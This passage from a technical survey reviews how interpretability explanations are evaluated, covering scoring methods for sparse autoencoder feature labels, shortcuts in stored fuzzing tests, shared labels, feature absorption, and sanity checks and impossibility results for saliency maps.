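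### Which measures catch a bad label

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* puts these tests and many others into a common framework. Each method scores a label by comparing two lists over a set of inputs: how active the component is on each input, and how well each input fits the label. Methods differ in the formula they use to compare the lists, who or what decides whether an input fits the label, whether they look at whole inputs or single words, and which inputs they use. For instance, showing people a neuron's top images and asking whether the label fits measures only recall.

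The paper illustrates the choice of formula with six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A "pets" neuron is active on the dogs and the cat. The table compares four possible labels by recall, precision and intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of images that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either.

| Label | Images that fit | Recall | Precision | IoU |
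|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/2 = 1 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Cat | 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/1 = 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| Pet | 3 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 |
| Animal | 6 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/6 = 0.5 | 3/6 = 0.5 |

When the correct label is "pet", recall gives "animal" the same score, and precision gives "dog" and "cat" the same score. Only IoU scores "pet" above all the others.

Two tests extend this idea to real neurons. The missing-labels test takes the correct list of inputs that fit a concept and randomly deletes about half of them, to imitate a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random inputs until the list is about twice as long, to imitate a label that is too broad. A good measure should give both altered lists a lower score. To pass, a measure had to do this for more than 90% of neurons, both in real vision and language models and in simulations of ideal neurons.

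Five of the 18 measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall). The table gives results on real neurons for some of the measures. The last column, from a separate experiment on neurons with known functions, shows how consistently each measure ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, with 1 as a perfect score.

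| Measure | Score fell with labels missing | Score fell with extra labels | Ranking of correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.84 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.77 |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |

Correlation is the best measure in the table when calculated on all inputs, but the worst at ranking labels when calculated on the top-and-random mixture. Bills and colleagues chose a sound formula, and the problem was the choice of passages.

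Most failures happen because concepts are rare. If a neuron is active on 100 inputs out of a million, and its label fits those 100 and another 100 besides, the label is right about 99.99% of inputs, so accuracy barely drops. IoU falls to 0.5 and correlation to about 0.71. But if the label is scored on 25 active inputs and 25 random ones, only about one such sample in 400 would include any of the extra 100 inputs. In all the others the correlation would be perfect, which is the same problem as with "2000 and 2001".

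AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen active input gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen inactive one. It also has trouble with labels that are too broad. Researchers often report detection scores as AUC, so harder inactive passages are especially useful for detection. A measure must pass both tests, but passing them doesn't guarantee that its scores are right.

### How current labels score

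The 2023 results are about GPT-4's labels for single neurons in an old model. Researchers now mostly label SAE features and use newer models to write the labels, but *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that the scoring systems from OpenAI and EleutherAI are still the most widely used. Paulo and colleagues found that labels for SAE features scored much higher than labels for neurons, and that labels by Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about as well as a person's.

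In the 2026 experiments by van der Ben and colleagues, Google's Gemini Flash wrote and scored labels for features of Pythia-160M. Mean simulation scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across four text collections. Mean detection scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. These averages are far above those for GPT-2 XL neurons, but the components, passages and scorers all differ, so the gap doesn't only reflect better explainers.

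Scores for individual features were much less dependable. Van der Ben and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features. When they drew new example passages each time, the share was about zero for simulation, 7% to 18% for detection and 16% to 35% for fuzzing. When they only reworded the labels, the share was 82% to 93% for simulation and detection, but only 24% to 27% for fuzzing.

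In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared explainers on features from two layers in each of three language models. The explainers included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, and one that they trained to produce labels from a feature's direction. Generative accuracy measures whether a model can use the label to write text that activates the feature. The input score measures how well the label captures the inputs that activate the feature. Both scores are out of 100, and the ranges cover the six layers.

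| Explainer | Generative accuracy | Input score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 16–38 | 38–70 |
| GPT-5 | 19–54 | 47–86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19–56 | 42–86 |
| Trained explainer | 27–58 | 51–84 |

Better explainers help, but even the best had a generative accuracy below 60 in every layer. GPT-4o-mini labeled one feature as responding to coding syntax and web development, but a sentence about an HTML template, written to match that label, did not activate it. The trained explainer named the programming language Dart and some of its libraries in its label for the same feature, and text written from that label activated the feature more strongly than any example on record.

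Tests like this favour narrow labels, as *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* points out. If the feature also responded to other programming languages, text about Dart would still activate it and the label would pass. The same caution applies to a result from neuroscience. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the neural code speak*, had an automated system describe what excites neurons in V4, a visual area of the macaque brain, and generate images from the descriptions. They tested the images on computer models of the neurons, not on the animals. For 96.1% of the neurons, these images produced responses above the 95th percentile of responses to natural images, compared with about 10% for random images. This is good evidence that short descriptions can identify something that strongly excites most of these neurons, but weaker evidence that they cover everything that does.

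A simple way to check whether a scorer uses a label is to replace it with another feature's label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) did this for 49 features of GPT-2 small on ordinary text. The average simulation score was 0.331 with the correct labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so the labels helped predict activation. However, the same paper found flaws in stored fuzzing tests that let a scorer do well without reading the label.

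### Experts who predict activation from a label

The strongest support from human judges comes from *Explanations that Transfer* (Bouchacourt and Brison, November 2026), a study of medical search. Bouchacourt and Brison trained an SAE on the numerical summaries that a search system makes of medical questions and documents. A language model then labelled each feature from the five passages and five questions that activated it most, and two passages that didn't activate it.

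Five medical experts then read 30 pairs of a label and a passage, and rated on a four-point scale whether the feature would be active. Their average ratings correlated at 0.81 with the features' actual activity and had an AUC of 0.92. They classified 27 of the 30 passages correctly, and all three errors were false negatives. People who knew the subject could evidently use these labels to predict when the features would be active on new text.

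The researchers drew the 30 features from the 60 with the best automatic scores, out of about 2,400 scored. The experts' results therefore apply to roughly the top 2.5% of labels. Across all the scored features, a language model predicting activation from the labels had an average AUC of 0.74, which fell to between 0.62 and 0.68 on five other medical collections. The scorer was a small model, so its mistakes, rather than worse labels, may explain some of the gap between 0.74 and 0.92.

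The task was also easier than the audit by Huang and colleagues, which likewise looked only at top-scoring labels. A passage counted as active only if the feature was among the 20 strongest for that passage, and as inactive only if the feature did not activate at all. This excluded weak activations, on which many labels did poorly elsewhere.

A plain list of distinctive words from each feature's top passages and questions had an average AUC of 0.73, almost as high as that of the labels written by the language model.

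## What a high score leaves open

### Tests that give away the answer

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Xupeng Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small. In a fuzzing test, a scorer uses a feature's label to judge marked words. The language models used as scorers averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.838. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on active passages and on inactive passages, so guessing scores 0.5. A rule that ignores the label and answers yes whenever the middle token is marked scored 0.979.

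The rule works because of how the software builds the tests. For each feature, it takes 20 passages that activate the feature and cuts each one to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the peak falls on the middle token in 91.3% of them. It then marks every token with at least 0.3 of the passage's maximum activation, which always includes the peak. The five inactive passages have no peak, so the software picks tokens to mark at random. But it resets the random number generator for each passage, so the marks land on the same positions in every inactive passage for a feature, and almost never on the middle one. The number of marks also distinguishes active passages, which had 1.9 on average, from inactive ones, which had 3.6. A rule that only counts marks scored 0.969.

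Neuronpedia didn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code and had to infer which version had produced the tests. If the marks in inactive passages were actually spread at random, about one inactive passage in five would have a mark in the middle, and the middle-token rule would score 0.880. It would then beat the language models in only 523 of the 1,001 tests. The counting rule's result is more certain, because the number of marks can be calculated from activations that Neuronpedia did store.

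Other tests had similar flaws. Newer Neuronpedia tests for one of Google's Gemma models don't centre the peak, and the middle-token rule scored only 0.552 on them. But counting marks scored 0.981, while the language models scored 0.794. EleutherAI's current software always marks one particular position in inactive passages, and a rule that checks this position scored 0.978. OpenAI's simulation data from 2023 list each neuron's five strongest passages first. Predicting activity throughout those five and nowhere else gives a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. GPT-4 didn't see the order, so it can't have used it to get its score. But a scorer can evidently get a fair simulation score by recognising which passages activate a neuron, without identifying the right words in them.

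These cues distort scores only if the scorers use them, and little evidence suggests that language models did. The middle-token rule gives the wrong answer on 16 of the stored passages for each scorer, and three language models each got 14 or 15 of those 16 right. But 16 passages are too few to show whether the models used the cues, and the scorers tended to be more accurate on features where counting marks worked well.

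Labels also helped on passages without a position cue. Chen cut ordinary text at random points, so the peak activation could fall anywhere, and had a commercial model called Jev predict each token's activation. Jev scored 0.331 with correct labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, while the best rule based on position alone scored 0.015. An open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored 0.194 with correct labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones. These simulation scores come from other scorers, so they are evidence that the labels carry information, but not that the stored fuzzing scores are sound.

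The cues probably affect the level of a score more than the order of features. Jev averaged 0.478 on Neuronpedia's stored passages and 0.331 on ordinary text, although the stored passages were also shorter and a larger share of them were active. The two sets of scores still ranked the features similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.73. In another experiment, Chen trained a small model on the stored passages to predict which tokens activate a feature. It scored 0.526 on features it had not seen in training, and 0.438 when trained without any labels. A score of 0.5 on such passages is therefore weak evidence for a label unless someone also reports what a scorer can achieve without the label.

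One way to fix fuzzing is to mark inactive passages in the same patterns as active ones. Chen proved that any rule based only on the marks would then score 0.5 on average, but has not built such a test.

### Settings that move the score

Researchers also use average label scores to decide which SAE design is best. This works only if the choice of design changes the scores more than arbitrary choices in the test do. Van der Ben and colleagues measured how scores changed when they varied the text collection, the random draw of example passages, the explainer and the wording of the label, and separately compared three SAE designs. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, the draw of passages accounted for 59% of the variance and the SAE design for less than 7%. Design mattered most for detection scores on Apertus-8B, where it accounted for 11% of the variance, compared with 50% for the text collection.

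Which design looks better can also depend on the measure. The Matryoshka SAE, one of the three, is trained so that small subsets of its dictionary must rebuild the activations on their own. Its scores differed from those of a standard SAE by 0.44 standard deviations on simulation but by only 0.01 on fuzzing.

The researchers recommend repeating a test with several draws of passages. They advise against relying on the scores if less than half of the variance comes from stable differences between features, or if the top features from two draws overlap less than twice as much as they would by chance. Comparing only the labels from different draws is not enough, because near-identical labels can get very different scores. The percentages are rough, since the study used one scorer, one layer in each model and at most 267 features per condition.

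*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits SAEBench, the most widely used set of tests for SAEs, and at first seems to contradict these results. SAEBench's label test is a form of detection, averaged over 1,000 randomly chosen features. Chanin ran the test five times on one SAE with different random seeds, and the scores averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of only 0.004. Chanin calculates that a difference of 0.016 between two SAEs is enough to rule out this kind of noise as the cause.

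Both results can be true because averaging cancels much of the noise in individual scores. If the errors are independent, the error in an average over 1,000 features is about 32 (√1000) times smaller than the typical error in a single feature's score. An average that is steady to within 0.004 could therefore come from scores with typical errors of up to about 0.13. SAEBench can give a repeatable figure for a whole dictionary, but a high score for one label may still be due to chance.

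A repeatable average may also fail to separate good SAEs from better ones. Chanin trained four deliberately different SAEs and scored saved versions of each throughout training. The four SAEs' label scores differed by 1.8 times as much as one SAE's score fluctuated between saved versions. For the error in the rebuilt activations, the ratio was 14.2. With normally distributed scores, a ratio of 1.8 would put the better of two SAEs ahead about 84% of the time, so Chanin seems too pessimistic in describing the choice of a winner from a single saved version as roughly a coin flip. But researchers usually compare SAEs that are much more alike. Among four similar Matryoshka SAEs, each trained from three random starts, the choice of SAE accounted for only 16% of the variance in label scores.

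In another part of the audit, Chanin shuffled the directions among the features without changing when each feature was active, so the SAE no longer rebuilt the activations properly. The score on a smaller version of the label test stayed at 0.790. Another test measures whether the features can be used to change one fact about a city or person without disturbing others, and its score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. A label's score therefore depends only on when the feature is active, so it would be the same even if the feature's direction were wrong.

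Chanin also checked some of SAEBench's other measures on artificial activations, where the correct features are known. On one of them, meant to reward SAEs for isolating an unwanted concept, a perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones. The label test can't be checked this way because the artificial features have no verbal meaning. It did pass a weaker check, because its scores rose steadily during training.

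### One label for many features

A label that reliably predicts a feature's activity may fit other features equally well. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, measured how often features share a label in a public set of 722 SAE features from two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. Experts had labelled these features by hand, using 235 different labels. Of the 722 features, 593 (82.1%) shared their label with at least one other, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns".

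McCann expresses the resulting ambiguity in bits. Identifying one of N equally likely features takes log₂ N bits, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed. If nₐ features share label a, someone who reads that label still needs log₂ nₐ bits. The average over all features is

remaining bits = Σₐ (nₐ / N) log₂ nₐ

Suppose four features have the labels "verbs", "verbs", "dates" and "names". Identifying one of the four takes 2 bits of information. The label "dates" or "names" identifies a single feature, but two features share the label "verbs", so telling them apart takes 1 more bit. On average, 0.5 bits are still missing once the label is known, so the labels provide 1.5 of the 2 bits.

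Identifying one of the 722 features takes log₂ 722, or 9.5 bits. The labels provide 6.65 of these bits, or 70%, and leave 2.85. Since 2 to the power of 2.85 is about 7, a reader who knows the label typically still has the equivalent of seven features to choose from. The label "plural nouns", which 101 features share, accounts for (101/722) × log₂ 101, or about 0.93 bits, which is a third of the remaining 2.85.

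The set isn't representative of SAE features in general. Most of its common labels are about grammar, such as "plural animate nouns" and "promotes singular verbs", and repeats are more likely when many features come from one subject. But McCann counted only exact matches, so "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) count as different labels. The study doesn't show how often language models repeat labels they write, though McCann expects them to do so at least as much as the experts.

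Whether a shared label does harm depends on how it is used. Someone who wants to find plural nouns in a text can watch all 101 features. Some of these features may be successive stages in how a model processes the same concept, which McCann accepts would be harmless. But successive stages can't account for all the shared labels, because the 101 features span 18 layers, an average of more than five per layer, and ten features labelled "she" all come from a single place in one model. A shared label makes a statement like "the model uses its plural-noun feature to choose the verb" ambiguous, because several features fit that description. It can also mislead someone who removes one feature and expects the concept to disappear.

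A shared label may also hide real differences between features. In notes beside the label "plural nouns", the experts wrote that particular features were active in algebra, in scientific and coding contexts, or mainly in certain positions in a sentence.

There are more exact ways to judge whether two features are interchangeable. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare the features' directions, the inputs on which they are active, and the changes in the model's output when each is removed. They prove that the first two can disagree completely. Two features can have the same direction and never be active together, or always be active together and have unrelated directions. If the output depends linearly on the layer's activations, then

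similarity of effects = similarity of activity × similarity of the directions' effects on the output

If the values on the right are 0.9 and 0.5, for example, the similarity of effects is only 0.45. Two features with the same label and nearly the same activity can therefore affect the output differently. A shared label is safest when the features are alike in all these respects.

Ordinary detection scores can't reveal the problem. If two features have the same label and are active on the same test passages, they get the same score. McCann proposes a discrimination score instead:

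1. Find the features whose active passages overlap most with those of the feature under test. These are its rivals.
2. For each rival, collect pairs of passages, with one that activates only the tested feature and one that activates only the rival.
3. Give a scorer the tested feature's label and have it estimate, for each passage, how likely that feature is to be active.
4. Calculate the share of pairs in which the passage that activates the tested feature gets the higher estimate.

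If "plural nouns" fits a feature and its rival equally well, the score will be about 0.5, even if the label does well in an ordinary test. With eight rivals and four pairs for each, the procedure takes about 32 times as much computation as a single detection score. McCann has not yet tried it on real labels. The procedure should at least skip the most harmless cases, because two features that are active on almost the same passages would yield hardly any pairs in step 2.

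McCann also suggests dividing a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label, a correction that requires less computation. This would cut a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" to less than 0.01, even if the label were accurate. An explainer could also avoid the penalty by changing a word in the label.

### Features that skip cases their label covers

An SAE sometimes divides one concept among several features, which is called feature splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this with first letters, which are easy to check. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, they found one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". Splitting is more common in SAEs that allow fewer features to be active at once. To detect it, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the best single feature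 for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. If an extra feature raised the classifier's F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted it as part of a split. Splitting does little harm if people know about all the parts, and both "L" features were easy to recognise from their top examples.

In the same experiments, one feature that looked like a detector for words starting with "S" had an F1 of 0.81 but did not activate on "short". The model can spell "short", and a classifier trained directly on the model's activations recognised the word's first letter. A different feature, which responds to forms of the word "short", was active instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the main feature's was, but the feature was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of information about the letter.

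Chanin and colleagues tested whether the model used this information by removing features one at a time and measuring how strongly the model still favoured the correct letter. Removing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect. After they took the "starts with S" component out of the "short" feature's direction, removing the feature no longer had a significant effect. The specific "short" feature was doing part of what the general "starts with S" feature normally does, which the researchers call feature absorption.

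Absorption follows from the penalty on total activation in SAE training. Suppose that **g** is the direction for "starts with S", **s** is the direction for everything else about the word "short", and the two are perpendicular and of length 1. The activations on "short" are then **g** + **s**, and an SAE can rebuild them in two ways:

| | Active on "short" | Total activation |
|---|---|---|
| Separate features | **g** and **s**, each at 1 | 2 |
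| Absorption | one feature with direction (**g** + **s**)/√2, at √2 | 1.41 |

Both ways rebuild the activations exactly, but absorption has the lower penalty. Absorption causes no errors elsewhere, because "short" always starts with "S", and the general feature can still handle the other "S" words. Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this kind of hierarchy.

They also demonstrated it on artificial data with four known properties. When the properties occurred independently, the SAE learned one correct feature for each. The researchers then changed the data so that one property, present in 5% of inputs, occurred only together with another, present in 25%. The feature for the more common property then stopped activating whenever the rarer one was present, so it missed a fifth of the inputs it should have detected. The effect does not depend on spelling. *Attribution-Guided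 Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a feature for numbers that stops responding to dates and percentages once the SAE has separate features for those.

Absorption is easy to miss because the cases a feature skips never appear among its top-activating examples and seldom appear in random inactive passages. Tests that start from the label are more likely to find such cases. Huang and colleagues used one to find a "days of the week" neuron that did not respond to "Thursday".

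Chanin and colleagues measured how common absorption is by looking for words whose first letter the classifier recognised but on which all the main features for that letter were inactive. They counted such a word as a case of absorption if one other feature clearly had the largest effect on the model's answer and that feature's direction was at least slightly aligned with the letter's. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the classifier got right. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives a simple example in which the main feature misses three of a concept's ten cases and other features cover them, so the rate is 30%.

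Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds for Gemma-2-2B and some for smaller Qwen and Llama models. It was more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries and in those with fewer features active at once. In very sparse SAEs, first-letter features tended to be usually right when active but to miss many words. In less sparse ones, they tended to catch more of the words but to be wrong more often when active. Changing an SAE's size or sparsity therefore reduces absorption at best.

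The measured rate is probably too low because it leaves out cases in which the main feature is only weakened or absorption is split among several other features. Newer versions of the test address this. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses one that counts partial absorption by up to three features, and extends the test from first letters to families of concepts. But the test still usually uses first letters, even for new designs such as the one in *Tree SAE* (2026), which learns features in a hierarchy. It is largely unknown how much absorption affects features for bias or deception, where a missed case could matter most.

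Features also stop activating for other reasons. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examines features that stop activating when a prompt becomes more specific, for instance when someone adds an adjective. Absorption would explain this if a more specific feature had taken over. According to the paper, that explanation is incomplete, because Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption, do not lose features at a clearly different rate. The labels of the lost features had slightly lower scores than those of features that stayed active, so an ordinary score may weakly indicate which features will be lost.

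Researchers can measure how often a feature skips cases without knowing why it skips them. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes a test in which a language model reads 15 passages that activate a feature and writes ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. Some features with clear, consistent top examples had only moderate or low sensitivity. When the researchers also gave the language model the feature's label in early trials, the passages it wrote were less likely to activate the feature.

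## What saliency maps taught about plausible explanations

Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. They were popular with vision researchers before anyone labelled SAE features. The maps looked right but often failed when tested, and Leavitt and Morcos criticized them.

### How a gradient map works

An image classifier gives every class a score and picks the class with the highest one. For an image **x** and the score S of one class, the simplest saliency map is the gradient

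E(**x**) = ∂S/∂**x**

The gradient has one number per pixel, which is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel alone became slightly brighter. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in training, finds all the numbers in one pass from the score back to the image. The map shows pixels with large absolute values as bright. If an image had only two pixels and the network's score were 3x₁ − 0.5x₂, the gradient would be (3, −0.5) for every image, and the first pixel would look six times as bright as the second on the map. In a deep network, the gradient differs from image to image.

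Raw gradient maps of ordinary networks look unstructured and barely resemble the image, according to *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019). Researchers therefore developed variants, many of which give cleaner pictures:

- **Gradient × input** multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value.
- **Integrated gradients** averages the gradient over a series of images between a baseline, often a black image, and the real one. It then multiplies the result by the difference between the two.
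- **SmoothGrad** averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image.
- **Guided backpropagation** sets negative gradients to zero at each layer on the way back.
- **GradCAM** uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarse map of regions. Guided GradCAM multiplies this by the guided backpropagation map.

A saliency map of a bird photograph looked good when the bird stood out from the branches, because people expected the network to rely on the bird. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) points out that visual appeal often guided the design of new methods. But nobody had the correct map to compare with. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) calls such pictures empty arguments, because people can't know what a true explanation looks like.

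### Randomizing the network

A saliency map that explains what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they replaced the weights of a trained Inception v3 network with random numbers, working back from the last layer to the first in 17 steps, and compared the map at each step with the original. They also randomized each layer on its own, with similar results. Second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it got more than 95% of them right, which it could do only by memorizing them. Its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

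| Method | Map after randomizing weights | Map after training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed | Changed |
| GradCAM | Changed | Changed and became more disconnected |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Looked similar, but signs changed | Signs changed, but the object was still visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Did not change | Changed, but still covered most of the object |

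Guided GradCAM's output also stayed the same no matter how many layers the researchers randomized. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the tested methods fully passed.

With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird was still recognizable after several steps of randomization. When the researchers ignored the sign of each value, the pixel rankings stayed close to the original. With the signs included, however, the correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. Someone looking at a map of only the size of each value would miss this change.

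An edge detector, a classical image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, produces a picture similar to a saliency map without using a network or training data. One of the two reasons Adebayo and colleagues found for this resemblance applies to methods that multiply by the input. A black background has the value zero and stays zero when multiplied, so a white digit on it remains visible even if the multipliers are random.

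The other reason is the structure of convolutional networks. Take a network that slides a single 3×3 filter across the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at the pixel in row i and column j is

∂S/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ wₖₗ

where k and l run from −1 to 1, w is the filter, and a is 1 where the filter gives a positive result and 0 elsewhere. In an even patch of sky, a is the same at every position, so the gradient is too. At the edge of a wing the pattern of ones and zeros changes, and the gradient changes with it. A random filter therefore outlines objects as well. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in deeper networks, but they derived it only for this one.

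### Is the test itself sound?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images confounds the weight test. Each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, contains only a digit. Untrained networks already form useful representations of images, so the maps for a random network and a trained one may both highlight the digit. Both maps could be correct, in which case their similarity would not reflect a flaw in the method. Photographs in ImageNet, on which Inception v3 was trained, often have one centred object and may cause the same problem.

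Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a trained network should use different parts of the image than a random one. In one, half of the digits lacked their bottom half, and the network had to classify each digit as complete or incomplete. In another, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of the two determined the right answer. Maps from a random network highlighted both photographs, while maps from the trained network highlighted only the espresso. This was true of both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation, which had previously failed the test and now passed. Yona and Greenfeld still accept that nobody should use a method whose maps don't depend on the network, but they doubt that the test can do more than rule out such methods.

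Their results show that guided backpropagation does respond to what a network has learned, at least on some tasks. They are less helpful for interpreting the map of a single bird photograph. If a network with random weights would produce nearly the same map, the map is not evidence of what the trained network learned, even if it happens to be correct.

Researchers have continued to use the checks. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends both to networks that locate objects in an image. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies weight randomization to a new classifier, finds that the maps change, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. That inference is too strong, because a method that produced meaningless noise from the network's weights would also pass.

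### Changes that should not matter

A method can also fail by responding to something irrelevant. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, compared two networks that differ only in how they encode brightness. If a neuron in the first layer computes **w**·**x** + b, then adding a constant **m** to every image and subtracting **w**·**m** from b has no effect on the result:

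**w**·(**x** + **m**) + b − **w**·**m** = **w**·**x** + b

In one experiment, one network received MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the other received the same digits with values from −1 to 0. The networks had the same weights and gave the same answer for every image.

Gradient maps and guided backpropagation maps were identical for the two networks. Gradient × input gave different maps because a black pixel is 0 in the first encoding and −1 in the second. Integrated gradients gave the same map for both networks when the baseline was the darkest possible image, but not when it was all zeros. When the shift had the shape of a checkerboard, the checkerboard appeared in the integrated gradients maps with either baseline. Standardizing the data beforehand prevents some of these failures, but not for every possible shift.

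Guided backpropagation passed this test after failing the weight test, so a method's result on one test does not reliably predict its result on another. Integrated gradients only partly passed each test.

Maps can also change when the image changes too slightly for people to see. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 ImageNet photographs that a network classified correctly and altered each pixel by at most 8 levels of brightness, without changing the predicted class. Even when the changes were random, the 1,000 most salient pixels before and after overlapped by less than 30% on average, although the overall shape of the map stayed much the same. Changes optimized to disrupt the maps altered them far more. In one photograph, they moved the salient region from a truck to a cloud above it.

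Ghorbani and colleagues don't blame the methods for this. A gradient map describes how the network responds to tiny changes around one image, and it may be accurate both before and after the alteration. The attack is possible because the gradient in a deep network can change direction sharply between two images that look the same. In a linear model, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the attack would be impossible. It is a mistake to treat the map for one image as a general account of how the network recognizes trucks.

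### Looking for an unknown flaw

People often want an explanation so they can check whether a network relies on something it shouldn't. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built networks with known flaws to see whether explanations would expose them. The networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays or identified dog breeds. During training, the images of one class had an extra cue: a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background. The researchers counted a network as flawed if adding the cue to other images made it switch to that class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time.

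They then made saliency maps of images with the tag and compared each with an ideal map that marks only the tag. On their similarity scale, 1 means identical, and unrelated images score well below 0.1.

| Method | Bone age: network uses the tag | Bone age: network ignores it | Dog breeds: network uses the tag | Dog breeds: network ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
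| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlight the tag when the network relies on it, but they highlight it nearly as much when the network doesn't use it. For dog breeds, the plain gradient highlighted the tag slightly more in the second case. Someone who saw only the maps could easily conclude that a sound network relies on the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed when a network relied on the blurred background.

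If the user doesn't know about the cue, the images they check may not contain it. On hand X-rays without the tag, the maps of flawed and normal networks had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert anyone. The lower figures support this only weakly, because those maps did differ. However, a user usually has no normal network for comparison, and a difference on images without the tag wouldn't show that the tag was the cue.

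The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier. Without any explanation, the median rating for the flawed network was 4. SmoothGrad maps lowered it to 3, whether or not people had been told about possible cues. The only group that clearly rejected the network, with a median of 2, had been told about the cues and used TCAV, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has chosen in advance.

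*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to compare explanations from flawed and sound networks, and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues after all.

### What some attributions cannot tell

All these experiments leave open whether a better method of the same kind would succeed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large family of methods can't answer certain questions reliably. ("Feature" here means one part of the input, such as a pixel or a person's income, and not an item in an SAE's dictionary.) The family includes integrated gradients and SHAP, which averages the effect of each input variable over many combinations of the others. Its members have two properties:

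- **Complete:** the attributions φⱼ of all variables add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline, Σⱼ φⱼ = f(**x**) − E[f(**X**)].
- **Linear:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per variable, each variable gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

Suppose two lending models use only income, and the baseline is an income of zero. Both models give a score of 0 at the baseline and 0.5 at $50,000. The first model's score rises steadily with income, while the second's rises to 0.6 at $40,000 and then falls steadily. Because income is the only variable, completeness fixes its attribution at 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 under both models for an applicant who earns $50,000. A raise would increase that applicant's score under the first model and lower it under the second, but the attribution can't show which model is in use.

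The theorem generalizes this. It considers any two ways in which the output might behave as one variable changes within a small range around **x**, and any rule for guessing between them from the attribution. Then

(worst-case chance of a correct guess for the first) + (worst-case chance for the second) ≤ 1

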